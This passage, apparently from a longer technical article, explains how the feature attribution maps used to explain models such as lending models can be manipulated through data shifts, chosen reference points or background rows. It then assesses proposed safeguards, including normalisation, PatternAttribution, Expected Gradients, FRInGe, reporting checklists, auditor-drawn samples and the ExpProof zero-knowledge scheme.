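Rejected applicants could also pool the decisions and explanations they received to look for inconsistencies. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can take an enormous number of cases when each explanation covers only a small region of similar people. If an applicant's region contains one person in a million, a pool of a million other applicants would include, on average, only one person from it. The proof covers methods such as LIME but not SHAP, which does not define such a region.

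*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, including Bordt, 2025) qualifies the 2022 argument. It examines whether an explanation narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. If a function can bend arbitrarily sharply, knowing that its slope is 2 at one input reveals nothing about its output a short distance away. But if the slope can change by at most 1 per unit, the output one unit further on must be between 1.5 and 2.5 higher. Similarly, SHAP scores are uninformative when decision trees can be any size, but informative when the trees are sufficiently shallow.

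A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by using a simple model and disclosing how simple it is. But this result assumes that the bank reports the true SHAP scores for the stated population, so it does not protect against a bank that cherry-picks the background rows.

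## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what does each one stop?

Safeguards that change how a program calculates the map help mainly against shifts of the data. Others restrict who may choose the calculation's settings, or require that person to disclose them, which helps mainly against reference points and background rows chosen to produce a desired map.

### Normalising the data

If an analyst subtracts the dataset's average from every input before computing a map, a constant shift no longer has any effect. Let $\mu$ be the average input. A shift of $m$ moves the average by $m$ too, so

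$$(x + m) - (\mu + m) = x - \mu$$

Subtracting the average input from every input cancels any constant shift, whether the shift is uniform or shaped like a checkerboard or a cat. For example, suppose a model has weights (2, 1) and the average input is (0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 0), gradient times input on the centred data gives (1, −0.5), both before and after a shift. Dividing each centred feature by its standard deviation also cancels a change of units.

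Centring makes the average input the hidden reference point, so a pixel that matches the average gets no credit. Centring also has to be the last step before the model, because a developer who adds a pattern after normalisation and adjusts the biases to compensate brings the original problem back.

Kindermans and colleagues warned that normalisation handles only the transformations it was designed for, and re-encoding is not one of them. In the invented lending example, binning changed a 30-year-old applicant's age to 40, and subtracting the average does not restore the original age.

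### PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution was the only reference-point method that resisted every shift in the digit experiments. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, designed it for a different purpose, to separate the part of the input that carries information about the output (the signal) from the part the model has to filter out (the distractor).

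Their main example can be pictured as two sensors, one recording a signal plus background noise and the other recording only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first, so its weights are $w = (1, -1)$. If the signal is 0.5 and the noise is 3, the readings are (3.5, 3) and the output is 0.5. Gradient times input gives (3.5, −3), a map that is mostly noise.

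PatternAttribution estimates from the data the direction $a$ in which the input varies with a neuron's output $y$, and uses it to set the neuron's root point $x_0$:

$$x_0 = x - a\,y, \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[x, y]}$$

If the signal and the noise are independent, only the first sensor varies with the output, so $a = (1, 0)$. The root point is then (3, 3), which is the noise alone. Each input receives the share $w_i a_i$ of the neuron's relevance, so the map is (0.5, 0).

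A constant shift leaves $y$ unchanged because the biases compensate for it. It also drops out of the covariance:

$$\mathrm{cov}[x + m,\, y] = \mathbb{E}[xy] + m\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y] - m\,\mathbb{E}[y] = \mathrm{cov}[x, y]$$

The weights are the same in both networks, so the shares $w_i a_i$ are the same too. Changing the units also leaves the shares unchanged, because the weight shrinks by the same factor as the covariance grows.

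For a neuron followed by ReLU, the method uses only the inputs that activate the neuron. The cancellation is exact if all the averages cover the same inputs, as they do in the formula in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). In the formula in Kindermans and colleagues' paper on input invariance, one average of $y$ instead covers all inputs, which leaves a remainder of $m\,(\mathbb{E}_+[y] - \mathbb{E}[y])$ in the numerator, where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over activating inputs. Their maps still looked identical, so either their program used the first formula or the remainder was too small to see.

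The 2017 paper that introduced PatternAttribution tested every neuron in the image network VGG16 and found that the learned directions captured more information about the neurons' outputs than the weights did. But a map of the signal can omit inputs that an auditor needs to see. In the sensor example, the second sensor gets zero, although raising its reading by 1 lowers the output by 1. A lending model could use a sensitive attribute as a correction of this kind, and PatternAttribution would give the attribute no credit.

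The method also estimates the covariances from data, so whoever supplies the data can influence them. It covers networks built from linear neurons with ReLU, max-pooling or softmax, which excludes the tree models common in lending. Sarpong and Commey caution that some methods that modify the backward pass produce nearly the same map after the network's weights are randomised, so users should test for this.

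### Averaging over many reference points

Erion and colleagues published Expected Gradients in 2021 to make Integrated Gradients (IG) less dependent on a single reference point. The method averages IG maps over many references, usually drawn from the training data. If those references are shifted in the same way as the explained input, the shift cancels in each map and therefore in the average.

Averaging also limits the damage that one odd reference can do. With 100 references, replacing one of them changes a feature's score by only a hundredth of the difference between the two individual scores. But someone who controls the whole set keeps a great deal of freedom. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the average is

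$$A_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \bar{x}'_i\big)$$

where $\bar{x}'_i$ is the feature's average over the references. A set of 1,000 rows then gives the same map as a single reference at their average, and a company only has to move that average. The cherry-picking experiments with SHAP did much the same thing with real records.

The method is also slow. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* that it needs many passes through the network. With a full path of 200 steps for each of 100 references, one map takes 20,000 gradients.

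### The 2026 versions of Integrated Gradients

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the reference by the model's output instead of its input. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they take to represent no information. The program has to find an input that produces roughly this prediction, starting from the photograph itself:

1. It records the network's probabilities for the photograph.
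2. It plans a route from these probabilities to equal ones. The square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares sum to 1, and the route follows the shortest arc on that sphere. With two classes and a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the halfway point is about (0.72, 0.28).
3. It changes the photograph in small steps so that the prediction moves from one point on the route to the next. Limits on each step keep the changes small, and a smoothing term discourages speckled patterns.
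4. At each step, it multiplies the change in every pixel by the slope of the class's logit. It adds up these products and reverses their signs at the end, since the path led away from the photograph.

The main test compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe's clearest advantage was on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the model's confidence. It had the best average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443.

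On the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, Blur IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred image, did better than all the other established methods. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that it benefited because the tests also removed pixels by blurring. This circularity makes such tests a poor way to judge reference points, so FRInGe's own scores do not prove that its reference is the right one. When the researchers made small changes to the input, FRInGe was not consistently steadier than IG, which had the better median on four of the six networks.

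FRInGe removes the need to pick a black, grey or blurred reference image, but an analyst can still choose the reference prediction. Replacing equal class probabilities with a prediction that favours one rival class changes what the scores explain. The program may also stop before it reaches the intended prediction, in which case the scores add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the point where it stopped.

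The method's resistance to shifts depends on the smoothing term. Without it, the path would move along with any constant shift, since the predictions and slopes are the same. But the smoothing term penalises roughness in the network's input image. A uniform shift adds no roughness away from the edges, but a checkerboard shift does, and can therefore alter the path and the map. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the path depends on how the input is represented.

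Path-Sampled IG is much simpler. It still starts from an ordinary reference point $x'$, but averages the IG maps for all the reference points on the straight line from $x'$ to the input. Kamalov and colleagues prove that a single integral gives the same result. If all points on the line are equally likely,

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

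The only difference from IG is the factor $\alpha$, which gives less weight to slopes near the reference point. The method therefore takes about as much computation as IG. Its scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line, rather than minus the output at $x'$ as in IG.

Path-Sampled IG does little to reduce the effect of the choice of reference. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), it gives (1/3, 1/3) with the reference (0, 0) and (0, 1/2) with the reference (1, 0). As in IG, the first feature gets no credit when it equals its reference value.

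Kamalov and colleagues also prove that, if the slopes contain independent random noise, the variance of the scores falls to one third of its value in IG. In simulations with three small functions, the ratio was between 0.334 and 0.339. But the scores shrink too. If the true slope is constant, each score is half as large as in IG, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. The lower variance therefore does not guarantee a more reliable ranking of features. The paper does not include a test on a real neural network.

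Spectral IG, whose results appeared earlier, changes only the path, and Kim and colleagues concede that it keeps IG's fixed reference.

Entropy-Regularized IG targets a different manipulation, making tiny changes to the input. At each step along the line, it divides the change in output among the features, using weights that increase with the square of each feature's slope. A setting called the temperature keeps these weights from becoming too unequal. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that the method's maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method.

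The drawback of this stability is that the method can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a model computes $2x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1. With the recommended temperature of 3, the scores are about 1.58 and 0.42, so $x_2$ gets about a fifth of the credit. On the other hand, a feature that equals its reference value can now get credit, because the formula does not multiply by the difference between them. The method still starts its path at a black image by default, and that choice can still affect the result.

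### Disclosing the choices

Another approach is to accept that maps depend on these choices and require people to state them. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution:

1. the model, how it was trained and which output the map explains
2. what counts as a feature, how features are grouped, and any clipping, smoothing or rescaling of the displayed map
3. the reference point or background data
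4. what stands in for an absent feature
5. the path, or the way the program samples combinations of features
6. which mathematical properties the method has and lacks
7. the number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the map changes when someone randomises the model's weights
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
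10. the known failures that may apply in this case

Two sample reports show that the answers can be short. The report for an image classifier specifies IG with 200 steps, a reference image blurred by 30 pixels, and an integration error below 1%. The report for a credit model specifies 1,000 background rows from the training data and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

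The third and seventh items would make it harder to switch the reference without disclosing it, or to rerun a method until it gives a favorable result. But the list does not explicitly include where the encoding puts zero, so someone could truthfully report "a reference of zero" without revealing whether that is a black image or a white one. The list also does not prevent a company from describing hand-picked rows as a random sample. Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and have not tested whether it reduces manipulation.

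They also suggest a sequence of checks for cases where two methods disagree. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their references and how they treat absent features, and then measures each method's approximation error. The disagreement is real only if it remains after all these checks.

### Several references and one extra number

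Showing maps for several reference points makes it harder for an analyst to mislead readers by choosing a convenient one. In the invented lending example, a reader would learn more from the range of scores for sex, −40 to 0 depending on the background row, than from the average of −20 alone. The analyst still chooses which references to include, so it helps to fix the set before seeing any maps.

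For methods that satisfy completeness, the analyst should also state the model's output at the reference point. This takes one extra run of the model and lets the reader check that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference point.

In the model with weights (2, 1), a zero reference gives an output of 0 before the shift of −1 and 3 after it. A reader who knew the original output was 0 would see that the comparison had changed.

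But a manipulator can avoid this by choosing a shift whose effects on the output cancel, such as (−1, 2), since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The output at the zero reference is still 0 and the scores still add up to 2, yet the map for the input (1, 0) changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Checking the output at the reference point can therefore reveal signs of manipulation but can't rule it out.

### Letting the auditor choose

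In the cherry-picking experiments, the company chose the background rows, and the auditor's statistical tests did not detect the cherry-picking. The direct remedy is for the auditor to choose the rows instead. The auditor already had the model's output for every person in both groups, so they could pick entries from that list at random and require the company to hand over those people's records. The auditor can then run each record through the model and check that it gives the listed output, which makes it harder to substitute a different record.

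This removes the company's control over the sample, but the auditor still has to decide which population to sample, such as all applicants or only the accepted ones. The auditor should also draw several samples, because even samples drawn honestly can give different rankings. The company may still object on privacy grounds, the reason it gave for limiting access.

Random background rows do not help if the company has binned the ages in all of them. Hwang and colleagues therefore call for audits of "data engineering decisions" as well as the model. They point out that rules could forbid biased sampling, but analysts have many legitimate reasons to bin a column or merge categories. They offer no technical defence, so an auditor has to look at how the company prepares its data.

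The most useful check compares the numbers the deployed model received when it made the decision with the numbers the explanation software received. If the model received an age of 30 and the software received an age of 40, the explanation is about a different person. If the company kept only the model's score, the auditor can compare totals, which would be 0.7 and 0.9 points in the invented example. Either comparison requires access to the deployed system or its records.

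### Proving that the explanation follows the declared method

Companies often refuse this access because they want to keep their models secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let a customer check an explanation without seeing the model. It works with LIME and its simple linear models, but does not cover IG or SHAP.

Before any applications arrive, a bank publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later find different weights that match it. The bank also commits to the settings for LIME or makes them public. For each application, the following happens:

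1. The customer sends their data and a random number.
2. The bank adds this number to a random number of its own, to which it committed earlier. The sum determines the points at which LIME tests the model, so the bank cannot try different samples until it likes the result.
3. The bank returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.
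4. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating LIME's search for the linear model with the smallest error, which supplies its scores. Their proof instead shows that the reported answer's error is close to a lower limit that no answer could beat.

They tested the system on three datasets about income and credit. For neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons, and 300 test points per explanation, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. A variant of LIME that first searches for the nearest input with a different prediction took 4.85 minutes. Rounding the weights to four decimal places, which the cryptographic software required, reduced accuracy by about 1%. These results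 show that the idea is practical for small models but give little indication of how much time and storage large ones would need.

A valid proof prevents the bank from using one model for the decision and a more innocuous one for the explanation, changing the settings for a difficult customer, or grouping a submitted age into a range only for the explanation. This is a real improvement over an ordinary report, which requires the customer to trust the bank on all these points.

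The proof does not show that the declared method was good. If the bank commits to misleading settings, every explanation will still come with a valid proof. The linear model in the paper's version of LIME also has no constant term, so a constant shift in the input encoding could change its scores. A similar system for SHAP would require the bank to commit to the background rows in advance. It could then prove that the bank used those rows, but not that they fairly represent the population.

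Yadav and colleagues also say that their system cannot stop a bank from training a model to make biased decisions and give innocuous explanations. Preventing that would require a proof about the training itself, and other researchers are working on such proofs.

### Safeguards against manipulations

None of the safeguards in the table reliably detects a model that someone has trained to mislead. The table omits two remedies described earlier because they address other problems. Averaging over a model's symmetries keeps maps consistent when the input moves, and explaining probabilities rather than logits removes the effect of a term added to every logit.

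| Safeguard | Constant shift | Convenient reference point or background rows | Bins or merged categories used only in the explanation | Different model used for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Stops it, if it is the last step before the model | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| PatternAttribution | Stops it | Partly: the covariances still depend on the data supplied | No effect | No effect |
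| Expected Gradients | Stops it, if the background data shift too | Partly: the choice moves to the background data | No effect | No effect |
| FRInGe | Partly: a pattern can still affect the smoothing | Partly: other settings remain | No effect | No effect |
| Spectral, Path-Sampled and Entropy-Regularized IG | No effect with a zero reference | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reporting checklist | Partly: it does not ask where zero lies | Exposes it, if the report is honest | Exposes it, if the report is honest | No effect |
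| Maps for several references | Partly | Exposes it, if the set is broad | No effect | No effect |
| Stating the output at the reference point | Often exposes it | Often exposes it | No effect without the original score | No effect |
| Background rows drawn by the auditor | Stops it, if the rows shift too | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Audit of the data preparation | Exposes it | No effect | Exposes it, with access to the deployed system | Exposes it, if the audit covers the model |
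| ExpProof, for LIME only | No effect | Does not cover IG or SHAP | Stops it for the data the customer submits | Stops it |
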